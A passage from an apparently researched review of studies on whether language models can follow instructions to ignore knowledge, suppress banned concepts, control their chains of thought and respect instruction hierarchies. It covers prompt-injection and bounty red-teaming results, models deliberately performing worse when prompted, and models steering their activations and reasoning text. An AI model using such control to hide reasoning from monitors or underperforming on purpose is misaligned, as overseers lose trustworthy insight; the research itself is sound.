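| Restate it, then recall dated facts | 0.664 | 0.586 | 0.702 |

Restating the cutoff accounts for most of the gain. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success, and one published example suggests that writing out a forbidden date makes a model more likely to give it as the answer. Under a cutoff of 2005, a model was asked when YouTube's programme for paying video makers began. It wrote in its reasoning that the programme started in 2007, then answered 2007. Asking for reasoning made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, presumably because that model reasons before answering anyway.

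The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of indirect questions in Gao and colleagues' test but 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' later test, which used the same instruction and similar scoring. Asai and colleagues dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff and offered four options instead of two, but it isn't clear that these changes explain such a large difference.

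They also asked Llama-3.3 70B whether 900 historical events, from the 13th century onwards, had occurred. The cutoff fell in the year of the event or up to nine years before it, so the right answer was always no. The plain instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time on average. Step-by-step reasoning helped in this test, raising success to 82.2%. Restating the cutoff and recalling dated facts succeeded 89.5% of the time.

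This is probably because the task rewards using the forbidden knowledge. A model can recall that a battle took place in 1815, compare that with a cutoff of 1810, and answer no. A person living in 1810 would also answer no, but because they had never heard of the battle. The correct answer was always no, so a model that denied every event in history would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the better prompts also made the model deny events from before the cutoff.

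Some of the sample answers clearly contain later knowledge. A model told to ignore everything from 2003 onwards still gave the modern definition of "flash mob", and one version of its answer mentioned the first well-known flash mob, which took place in 2003. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

### How much hindsight stays in a forecast?

A probability can show traces of hindsight that don't appear in a multiple-choice answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had been settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest were settled after every model's training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models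 should have done about equally well on both groups.

The researchers scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models encode heavily reported events such as elections more deeply, which makes them harder to suppress.

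This almost never showed in the models' written reasoning. An automatic check found that over 98% of the reasoning texts did not mention later events. The models trained for reasoning mentioned them slightly less often than the others did, but kept a larger gap (0.097 against 0.067).

That need not contradict the success of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on indirect questions, because the two tests measure different things. A model passes the multiple-choice test if it can reconstruct the older answer, whatever else it remembers. A forecast, however, may shift slightly towards the known outcome even if no sentence in the reasoning explains the shift.

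Even a small move matters. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a contaminated forecast as a blend of an honest forecast h and the remembered outcome y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy,

where w is the weight on the memory. The squared error then shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². Suppose the honest forecast for an event is 40% and the event happens, for an error of 0.36. With w at 0.5 the forecast becomes 70% and the error 0.09, so half of the memory removes three quarters of the error. A weight of 0.3 still removes 51%. A researcher who sees a moderate forecast of 70% has no reason to suspect hindsight, but the model's score has improved enormously.

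Zhang and Stadie also object to comparing scores before and after the end of a model's training data, because models legitimately have more information about periods close to that date. When Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions settled after each model's training data ended, four still did better on the earlier of these questions, by as much as 0.061. That is about the size of the gaps Li and colleagues attribute to failed forgetting.

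The objection is weaker for a cutoff instruction. A model told to forget everything after January 2023 breaks the rule if it uses general news from 2024, even if it was never trained on the question's outcome. But even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably find a question settled in 2025 harder than one settled in 2023, because it is further from the cutoff. Human forecasters scored almost the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), but they made their predictions when each question opened rather than in January 2023.

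The better evidence comes from questions settled in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers that period, scored 0.136 on them, and GPT-5.1, whose data ends in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions neither could have seen. Zhang and Stadie's corrected estimates found no significant leakage in five models and a clear jump for GPT-5.5 at the end of its training data. But their tests would have missed effects below roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so the results don't rule out leakage of the size Li and colleagues describe.

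Another way to look for hindsight is to examine the reasons a model gives. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into separate claims and checked when each claim became public. They also reran the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how far each one moved the prediction. Their leakage rate is

(|φ₁|ℓ₁ + … + |φₙ|ℓₙ) / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|),

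where φᵢ is the influence of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim dates from after the cutoff and 0 otherwise. With only a date in the prompt, the rate was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions whose outcomes no model could have seen, it was 0.6% or less. Asking the models to review their own claims lowered the first two rates to below 2%.

These rates are low, but they cover only the reasons a model writes down. They probably understate how much later knowledge affects the predictions, because Li and colleagues found suspiciously good forecasts even when the written reasoning showed no sign of that knowledge.

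Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables, and it often reproduced them almost verbatim. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that instructions to respect a historical boundary didn't prevent this.

A model that never learned something behaves differently from one told to ignore it. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models each trained from scratch on text up to a given year. A model with a 2020 cutoff gets steadily worse at predicting text from later and later years, because it has no knowledge of them.

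### Simulated pupils who know too much

Trainee teachers can practise on a simulated pupil, a model whose prompt lists what the pupil can do and misunderstands. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies how often such a pupil shows what it calls competence leakage, which is knowledge or skill beyond the pupil's assigned profile.

One of their pupils, Raphael, is in third grade and can't borrow in subtraction. In each column he takes the smaller digit from the larger, so for 325 − 74 he gets 351. If asked how many apples are left when someone takes 30 from 325, he should say 315. The model playing Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, instead. In another conversation, it explained that Raphael's mistake was to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one. Trainees are supposed to discover that misunderstanding themselves, so they learn little when the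 pupil explains it to them.

The researchers examined 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 conversations with teachers, covering addition, subtraction and a science experiment. They classified 488 departures from the assigned profiles. Up to 65% of the 488 showed too much competence, and the share was lowest in addition (44%) and highest in subtraction (79%). The rest included cases where pupils failed at something they should have been able to do.

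Next they took leaks from the subtraction and science tasks and tested whether the same teacher question would cause another leak. They asked the question with no prior conversation, after the original conversation, and after a new conversation in which the model wrote its own earlier replies. The table gives the leak rates for GPT-5.3-chat, which produced the original leaks.

| How the model received the question | Subtraction | Science |
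|---|---|---|
| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the original conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| With the original conversation as separate turns | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a newly generated conversation | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Xu and colleagues chose cases in which the model had already leaked, and all 130 conversations contained at least one violation, so none of these figures is a base rate. Randomly chosen questions to Raphael would presumably cause far fewer leaks.

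The selection also complicates the comparison between the rows. A model is most likely to repeat a failure in the conditions that produced it, and replaying the original conversation recreates those conditions almost exactly. The newly generated conversation is a fairer test of whether conversation as such encourages leaks, and in the subtraction task it raised the rate by only eight percentage points over the single question. Four models served as judges. People reviewed about 200 of the verdicts on which the judges largely agreed and accepted 81% of them, so small differences in the rates are weak evidence.

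More capable models generally leaked less. Part of GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.3-chat may come from how the cases were selected, since GPT-5.3-chat had failed all of them. Setting GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort slightly lowered its leak rate for single questions but raised it in the versions with a conversation.

On reading tests, by contrast, more capable models were slightly less realistic. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six, who got 68.7% of the questions right on average. They told the models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added that the pupil might make mistakes. GPT-5.4 got 97.4% right and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%. Smaller models from the same companies scored slightly lower, which was closer to the pupils' average.

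The difference between the prompts may explain the conflict. Raphael's profile spells out a faulty procedure, and more capable models follow detailed procedures better. A prompt that asks only for a typical fifth-grader doesn't specify which questions such a child would get wrong, so the model falls back on its strong tendency to answer correctly.

Balog and Bakken got better results by withholding information. In one version, the model read the text and noted down at most four facts, then answered from its notes alone after the program removed the text. The gap between Llama-3.3 70B's average score and the pupils' fell from 27.9 percentage points to 3.7, and the gap for GPT-5.4 fell from 28.7 to 12.9. Choosing the four facts at random worked about as well, so most of the effect came from having less information.

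That remedy suits a reading test because the answers are in a text that the program can remove. Raphael's knowledge of borrowing is in the model's weights, so it can't be removed by editing the prompt.

### Can models make human mistakes at all?

Evidence suggests that models have learned what they would need to feign ignorance convincingly. Their initial training teaches them to predict text by people, including people who are wrong. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans found that models of the time often repeated popular misconceptions, and that larger models generally did so more.

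More recent work suggests that the later training of chat assistants causes part of the problem. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared models before and after instruction tuning on five collections of real conversations. The untuned models continued the dialogue, while the tuned models were instructed to simulate the user. For the untuned models, human replies were about as predictable as the models' own. For the tuned models, their own replies were highly predictable and human ones much less so, which suggests that their writing had become narrower.

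This evidence concerns how people write in general, not the particular errors of a third-grader. It is also of limited help to someone writing instructions, because the models that imitated people best had not been trained to follow them. Kang and colleagues get a model to imitate a particular person by putting samples of that person's conversation in the prompt. They add that the output of untuned models sometimes drifts off topic.

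*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments showing that models can perform worse on a test when prompted to.

### Wrong on purpose, or wrong for lack of knowledge

Deliberately failing a test produces a different pattern of errors from not knowing the answers. On questions with four options, guessing gets about 25% right, so someone who gets none right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. A model could disguise this by answering a quarter of the questions correctly, but it would still have to choose which ones carefully, because real learners' errors aren't random.

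Balog and Bakken tested that point by changing correct answers to wrong ones at random until a model's average matched the pupils'. The questions the model then missed had almost no relation to the ones the pupils found hard. An instruction to act as a below-average student worked no better. It had little effect on one model, and the other still fell short of the version with limited notes. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly reports that prompts that weakened a model's performance did not reliably reproduce learners' typical errors.

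Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, and that a prompt can at best keep its output within stated limits. They set out three requirements for a simulated learner. It should apply a misconception wherever the misconception is relevant. Its errors should follow from its stated limits and stay the same across equivalent questions. Outside those limits, it should perform at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random mistakes. Raphael should therefore answer 18 − 9 correctly at once and get 315 for 325 − 30. An answer of 300 would also be wrong, but it would not help the teacher understand how he thinks.

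A model can meet all three requirements and still be able to borrow, as long as it follows Raphael's procedure instead of the usual one. This works just as well for a trainee teacher, who deals only with what Raphael says. The model can imitate Raphael because somebody could write down his faulty procedure. The forecasting researcher has no similar description to give the model, because nobody knows what probability it would have given in January 2023.

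Asai and colleagues' scoring gives a rough idea of how often models merely avoid the current answer. Besides the strict score, they counted how often a model gave any answer other than the present-day one. When GPT-4o restated its cutoff, it avoided the present-day answer on 77.2% of indirect questions but gave the right earlier answer on only 64.6%. On about one question in eight, then, it avoided the current answer without finding the earlier one. The true share of mere avoidance may be higher, because Gao and colleagues had asked for questions with only two plausible options out of four, so a model that rejected the current answer could often find the older one by elimination.

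Examining the activations might show whether the forbidden fact is still affecting the answer. A test of behaviour alone would need two models that differ only in whether they learned that fact, and Zhang and Stadie have built such a pair for another purpose. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy trained on the outcomes made better forecasts, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question. If a cutoff instruction stopped a model from using the outcomes it had learned, giving both copies that instruction would eliminate the advantage.

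## Does an instruction change the internal processing or only the answer?

A model's forecasts can show traces of hindsight even when its written reasoning contains none. The text alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether an instruction to leave something out also keeps it out of the computation. Researchers have examined activations to find out, mostly by telling a model not to mention a subject and then checking whether they can still detect the subject there.

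### How a probe works

Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. Its input is the list of activations at one position and layer, which in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each activation h by its own weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

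To train a probe for white bears, researchers run the language model on sentences with and without white bears. They adjust the probe's weights until sentences about white bears score near 1 and the others near 0, then test the probe on new sentences. The language model's weights don't change.

In an invented example with only two activations, the probe has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 give a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. If the first activation falls to 0.2, the total is −1.1 and the score is 0.25.

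A high probe score shows that a simple formula can extract the concept from the activations, but not that the model uses the concept. Suppose every later component of the network multiplies that first activation by zero. The probe would still recognise white bears, but changing the activation would not affect the reply. To show that the model uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations that represent it and see whether the behaviour changes, as they do for a whole task when they insert a task vector. A low score is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, because the network may encode it in a way the formula is too simple to extract.

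### Telling a model to leave out the white bear

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues described how an instruction not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 17 categories of concept, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and wrote 136 short tasks such as "Describe an arctic environment."

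Each task came in five versions. One had no further instruction, and another told the model to include the concept. A third banned the concept by name ("Do not mention white bear."), and a fourth banned any allusion to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The last banned something unrelated, such as flowers. The table gives average probe scores at the layers where the ban by name raised the score most.

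| Where the probe read | No instruction | Include the concept | Ban by name | Ban by description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Average over all tokens, layer 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| The concept's own words, layer 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 |

Banning a concept by name raised the score by 0.278 at the last token and by 0.632 on average over all tokens, compared with giving no instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that banned concepts often remain readable inside the model even when the reply avoids them.

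Over most layers, models and methods, scores were highest with an instruction to include the concept, lower with a ban on it, and lowest with no instruction. The paper doesn't claim a white-bear effect in the strong sense, which would require the concept to be more readable under a ban than under an instruction to include it.

### What is the probe reading?

An average over all tokens includes the words "white bear" in the prompt. A probe trained to recognise white bears should score those words highly whether "include" or "do not mention" comes before them. As expected, the scores at those words are identical at layer 0, at 0.802 for both instructions. Layer 0 is presumably the network's starting representation of each token, before any attention head has run, so the words "do not" can't yet have had any influence. At that layer, the ban already scores 0.583 higher than no instruction. The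 gap peaks at 0.810 at layer 4, so most of what the probe detects there was present in the prompt.

Reading only the last token avoids the averaging, but the prompts end in different words. The ban ends with the name of the concept, whereas the instruction to include it ends with "in the description". In early layers, the activations at a position mostly reflect that token and its near neighbours. This would explain why, in the table, the concept of white bears was slightly less readable after an instruction to write about them than with no instruction.

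Deeper layers at the last token are more informative because the model starts its reply from that position. In those layers, the concept gradually became less readable under the ban, but stayed readable through the middle and later layers when the model was told to include it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the network may represent the banned concept early, as it interprets the instruction, and then weaken that representation. If so, the ban changes the internal processing at the position where the reply begins.

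Banning the concept by description, without naming it, raised the score in every row of the table, so the probe isn't merely detecting the name. But the description contains "white", "mammal" and "arctic", and a good probe for white bears should respond to that combination whatever the model is told to do with it. A matching instruction to include a large white mammal would have been a fairer comparison, as would scores taken only from the words of the reply.

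Two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, gave similar results for the ban by description when the researchers averaged over all tokens.

| Model | No instruction | Ban by description | Include the concept | Layer with the largest effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 | 28 (the last) |

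The order is the same in all three models, but in Mistral the effect is largest at layer 0, before the words of the prompt have interacted. The effect persists into late layers in every model, though the average in those layers still includes the positions of the description.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how much attention Llama's heads gave the concept's words. The average was slightly lower under the ban (1.0%) than under the instruction to include the concept (1.2%), but some heads in the middle layers gave the words more attention under the ban, one of them by nearly seven percentage points. However, the words appear in different places in the two prompts, which alone could affect how much attention some heads give them.

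### Does the reply drift towards the banned concept?

A concept that still influences the computation might show up in the reply indirectly. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might write more than usual about chopping. To test for this, Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how close in meaning each reply was to the concept.

| Instruction | Average similarity to the concept | Replies that name the concept |
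|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Include the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Ban by name | 0.284 | 0% |
| Ban by description | 0.282 | 0% |
| Ban on something unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |

In matched comparisons, banning the concept by name raised the replies' similarity to it by 0.012 over no instruction, about a tenth of the effect of telling the model to include it. But banning something unrelated raised the similarity more. Banning the concept therefore appears to have moved the replies away from it compared with an unrelated ban.

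The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers excluded replies that broke the ban from this analysis. Of the 408 replies under the ban by name, 33 are missing. If all 33 were excluded for breaking the ban, the failure rate was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% of replies that named the concept with no instruction.

This exclusion also distorts the comparison of meanings. The replies written without a ban, or under an unrelated one, still include those that name the concept, which raises their average similarity to it, so the real drift under the ban could be larger than 0.012. Because the differences are this small and the groups were filtered differently, the experiment can't show whether a ban makes replies closer to a concept in meaning or further from it. The model also named the concept in fewer than half of its replies when told to include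 it, so it was not very good at following instructions.

Other experiments on banned concepts have produced conflicting results. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that a banned concept became more accessible immediately after the ban. This rebound grew when longer or more meaningful distracting text followed the ban, while repetition helped the model suppress the concept. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplified the forbidden word, while early layers suppressed it. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes showed roughly the reverse, with the concept often most readable in early layers and less so in the middle, though a probe score and a rebound are different measurements.

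*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Kowalski et al., 2026), a broader study, asked models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. In almost every model, the concept was then no easier to detect than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Copying tasks are useful because the words of the reply stay the same whatever the instruction. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced a version of this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in October 2025). He told nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and in a second prompt told them not to think about that word. Any difference in the activations on the sentence's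 tokens therefore had to come from the instruction.

To detect the word, Lindsey took the model's activations on a prompt about it and subtracted its average activations on prompts about many other words. The result is a direction in activation space. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on each token of the copied sentence matched that direction, using the directions for unrelated words as a baseline.

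All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to think about it. The difference in strength was generally larger in older and less capable models. It usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end.

The models differed most in the final layer. The word was still detectable there in the Claude 3 models, as if they were about to write it, but in Claude Opus 4.1 its signal had returned to the baseline. Lindsey concludes that in models like Opus 4.1 the word has effectively no effect on the output. That is reasonable for the next token, but attention heads at later positions can still use the traces in the middle layers, so those traces could affect later words. Later research by Anthropic also describes patterns in Claude's activations that each correspond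 to a particular word and can be active without Claude writing it.

The two instructions differ by a "don't", so Lindsey checked whether any pair of positive and negative phrases would have the same effect. The statements "I often think about" and "I don't often think about" a word produced a much smaller difference or none. But promising the model a reward if it thought about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to. The effect seems to depend on whether the prompt asks for or rewards thinking about the word, not just on whether the sentence contains a negation.

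Lindsey's simple explanation is that some attention heads probably attend slightly to almost all earlier text, and so carry a trace of "aquariums" to every later token. On this account, the instruction could mark the word as more or less worth attending to, which would strengthen or weaken that trace. This fits the mathematics of attention, since softmax gives some weight to every position a head can attend to, including that of a word named in a ban.

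The experiment used only a few wordings, and the copied sentence did not involve aquariums. The cooking assistant's rule is harder to follow, because a request for a Python program brings up the subject that the rule excludes.

### A test of use

Another experiment in Lindsey's study goes beyond reading activations and gives an example of evidence of use. The researchers gave a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

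The researchers then retroactively added the activation pattern for "bread" at the positions of the original sentence, before the forced answer. The model now often accepted "bread" as its intended answer and made up a reason for it. They used patterns for random other words as a control, and adding the "bread" pattern after the forced answer didn't have a similar effect. The tests covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Changing the representation changed the behaviour, which is evidence that the model uses earlier activations when it judges its own answer.

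A comparable test of a ban would leave the instruction in place and remove the direction for "white bear" from the activations. If the replies stayed the same, the readable trace had no effect on them. If the model began to mention bears, the trace was probably helping it follow the ban, since a network may need to represent a forbidden concept to recognise and avoid it. If the replies moved further from the subject, the trace had been pushing them toward it. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave such interventions to future work.

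### Changing activations without changing the words

Lindsey told the models which concept to think about. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the models infer from examples what to change. The researchers labelled sentences about moral and immoral behaviour 0 or 1, based on the output of a morality probe run on the model's own activations. The prompt contained up to 256 of these labelled sentences, followed by an instruction to imitate one of the labels.

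In one task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers supplied a sentence chosen at random, so the model could change only how it processed the words. They measured success as the difference between the average probe scores under the two labels, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

Activations in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models shifted in the requested direction in both tasks, but much less when the sentence was fixed. In that condition, the early layers hardly changed. The effect generally grew with depth and model size, and was stronger in Llama than in Qwen. It fell sharply at the last layer, much as the trace of "aquariums" did in Claude Opus 4.1.

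*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that a model can succeed in the writing task by choosing words such as "help" and "kind", which raise the morality score. This is a good objection to the larger effect, but it doesn't explain the smaller one, where the words were the same under both labels. Lindsey raises the possibility that the model was preparing to write moral or immoral words, which the researchers' sentence then replaced. The aquarium experiment has a similar weakness, although the model was told to write only the given sentence.

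On either reading, the instruction modestly changed how the network processed identical words. Much of the larger effect came from letting the model write different words. Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could control only some directions in their activations, mainly those with a clear meaning or those along which the activations vary a lot. An operator's rule may therefore have little influence over parts of the computation that a prompt can't easily describe.

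### Rules about the reasoning text

An operator can also give instructions about the chain of thought. A model that follows them may still use a forbidden capability internally. If the chain of thought violates the instructions, they clearly don't constrain the whole process, even when the final answer complies.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with six kinds of rule. The rules were to use a particular language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, write in the JSON data format, use only capital letters, or avoid commas. In one condition, the rule applied to the chain of thought. In the other, the model had to write its reasoning in the answer and follow the rule there.

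On average, six open models followed instructions 15.6% of the time in the chain of thought and 57.3% of the time in the answer. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate in its answers, 78.7%, but followed instructions in its chain of thought only 25.0% of the time. In a typical failure, DeepSeek-R1 was told to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. It began by discussing the word limit, which already took more words than allowed, and then gave the correct answer.

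Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. No model ever wrote its chain of thought in capital letters or JSON when told to, although gpt-oss-120b used JSON in its answers 75% of the time. Every model met the language rule more than 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. But 14 of the 52 language items required English, so a model that always reasons in English would pass about 27% of them regardless of the instruction. The word limits were also loose enough for some ordinary chains of thought to meet them by chance. The true rate of obedience was therefore probably below 15.6%.

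Models also followed the rules less often on harder question sets, even after Kwon and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning. When they told a model that its reasoning had broken the rule and let it try again, compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points on average but stayed below 45% in every model. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples of compliant reasoning, which raised its compliance from 11% to 27% and lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%.

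Kwon and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers and puts little weight on how the reasoning is written. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) supports this. It reports that training for reasoning and longer chains of thought often make models worse at following a user's constraints when solving mathematics problems.

Leading closed models had the same weakness in early 2026. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics problem, only 5% of the time. Newer models have much more control over their reasoning text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The earlier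 GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 1.7% and 16.1% of chains of that length.

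## Does an instruction hold through long conversations and competing instructions?

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one rule and one request. In a working product, the user may ask for what the rule forbids, the conversation may run to fifty messages, and the system prompt may contain dozens of other rules. The operator also has to choose one wording of the rule, and another might work better.

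### When the user contradicts the operator

A model puts the operator's instructions above the user's only if it has learned to. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a fixed ranking called the instruction hierarchy and trained models to follow it. System messages come first, then users' messages, then text returned by tools such as search engines. OpenAI later added a level for developers' messages, between its own system messages and users' messages.

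Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, give the ranking an exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th source would accept, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The cooking company accepts only replies about food. A user who wants the recipe in French narrows the acceptable replies further, and the model should comply. If a user wants a Python program, no reply can satisfy both the company and the user, so the model should ignore the request. Taken literally, the formula would also discard a whole message that asks for a recipe and a program, so it works only if the model first splits such a message into separate instructions.

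*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from the user's text, but the user's message asks for a translation into Spanish. The paper compares such conflicts with two easier settings, one with no conflict and one with all the instructions merged into a single user message. The table gives average scores over nine tasks.

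| Model | Single message | System and user agree | System and user conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

All of these models could do the tasks, and most of them then did what the user wanted. Explaining the ranking in the system prompt hardly helped. It raised Llama's score under conflict from 14.0 to 17.1 and lowered GPT-4o's score on tool use from 63.2 to 56.0.

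*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on conflicting constraints that a program can check, such as a system message that requires at least ten sentences and a user message that asks for fewer than five. Given only one constraint, the models met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the system message in 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies on average. Each pair was also tested with the two constraints swapped between the system and user messages, so a model that always followed the same constraint, wherever it appeared, would have scored 50%. All six scored lower, partly because some replies met neither constraint.

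When instructions conflicted, all the models tended to choose lower case over capitals and more sentences over fewer, regardless of which source had asked for them. Labelling the instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stating which takes priority raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's obedience from 20.3% to 76.8%. Operators can seldom do this, because they can't label an instruction the user hasn't written yet. The conflicts also concerned length and format, which many operators would be happy to let the user decide.

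### Training a model to respect the ranking

Guo and colleagues published their training data in March 2026. Each item has a high-ranking rule, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, a blank for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks whether a reply obeys the rule. During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the blank with a message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, tests it on that model, and revises it based on the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the replies that passed the check more likely.

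The rules are deliberately easy to follow, so that a failure reflects the conflict between instructions and not the difficulty of the task. Some items contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. A model that refuses everything suspicious loses reward on these items.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Only some of the tests resembled the training data. When the researchers put a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary chat, and its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%. Without the harmless lookalikes, the model's helpfulness score on the safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

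Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for each success. The attackers got GPT-5-Mini to break its rules in 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version (about 52, compared with 33). Having the same model check each reply before release reduced their success rate to 7.1%.

Newer models do much better than those of 2025, but results vary by model and by instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations in July. On average, the models obeyed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time. Among the published examples, the rate ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. Models followed a rule naming the permitted topic 97.1% of the time, though these tests did not use the elaborate disguises that misled many models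 in the earlier tests of scoping. They followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time.

The models were less reliable when the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output, such as a product description the assistant had looked up. They kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in every case, and Qwen 3 235B did so in 5.4% of cases.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on the company's own automated tests of the hierarchy. The attacks came from the same family of automated attackers that the company trains its models against, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

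### Over many turns

Models may also follow a rule less over a long conversation even when nobody tries to override it. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of recent research, describes a 2026 test called SEQUOR, which measured compliance over 50 turns with rules taken from real conversations, on matters such as style, language and format. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several rules at once. When a rule was replaced halfway through, compliance returned to its initial level and then declined faster than before.

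A judge model scored those replies, and such judges can be lenient. In another study that Kutomanov describes, a judge passed 65.7% of replies to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3%. SEQUOR's decline is still informative if the judge was equally lenient at the start and the end of a conversation.

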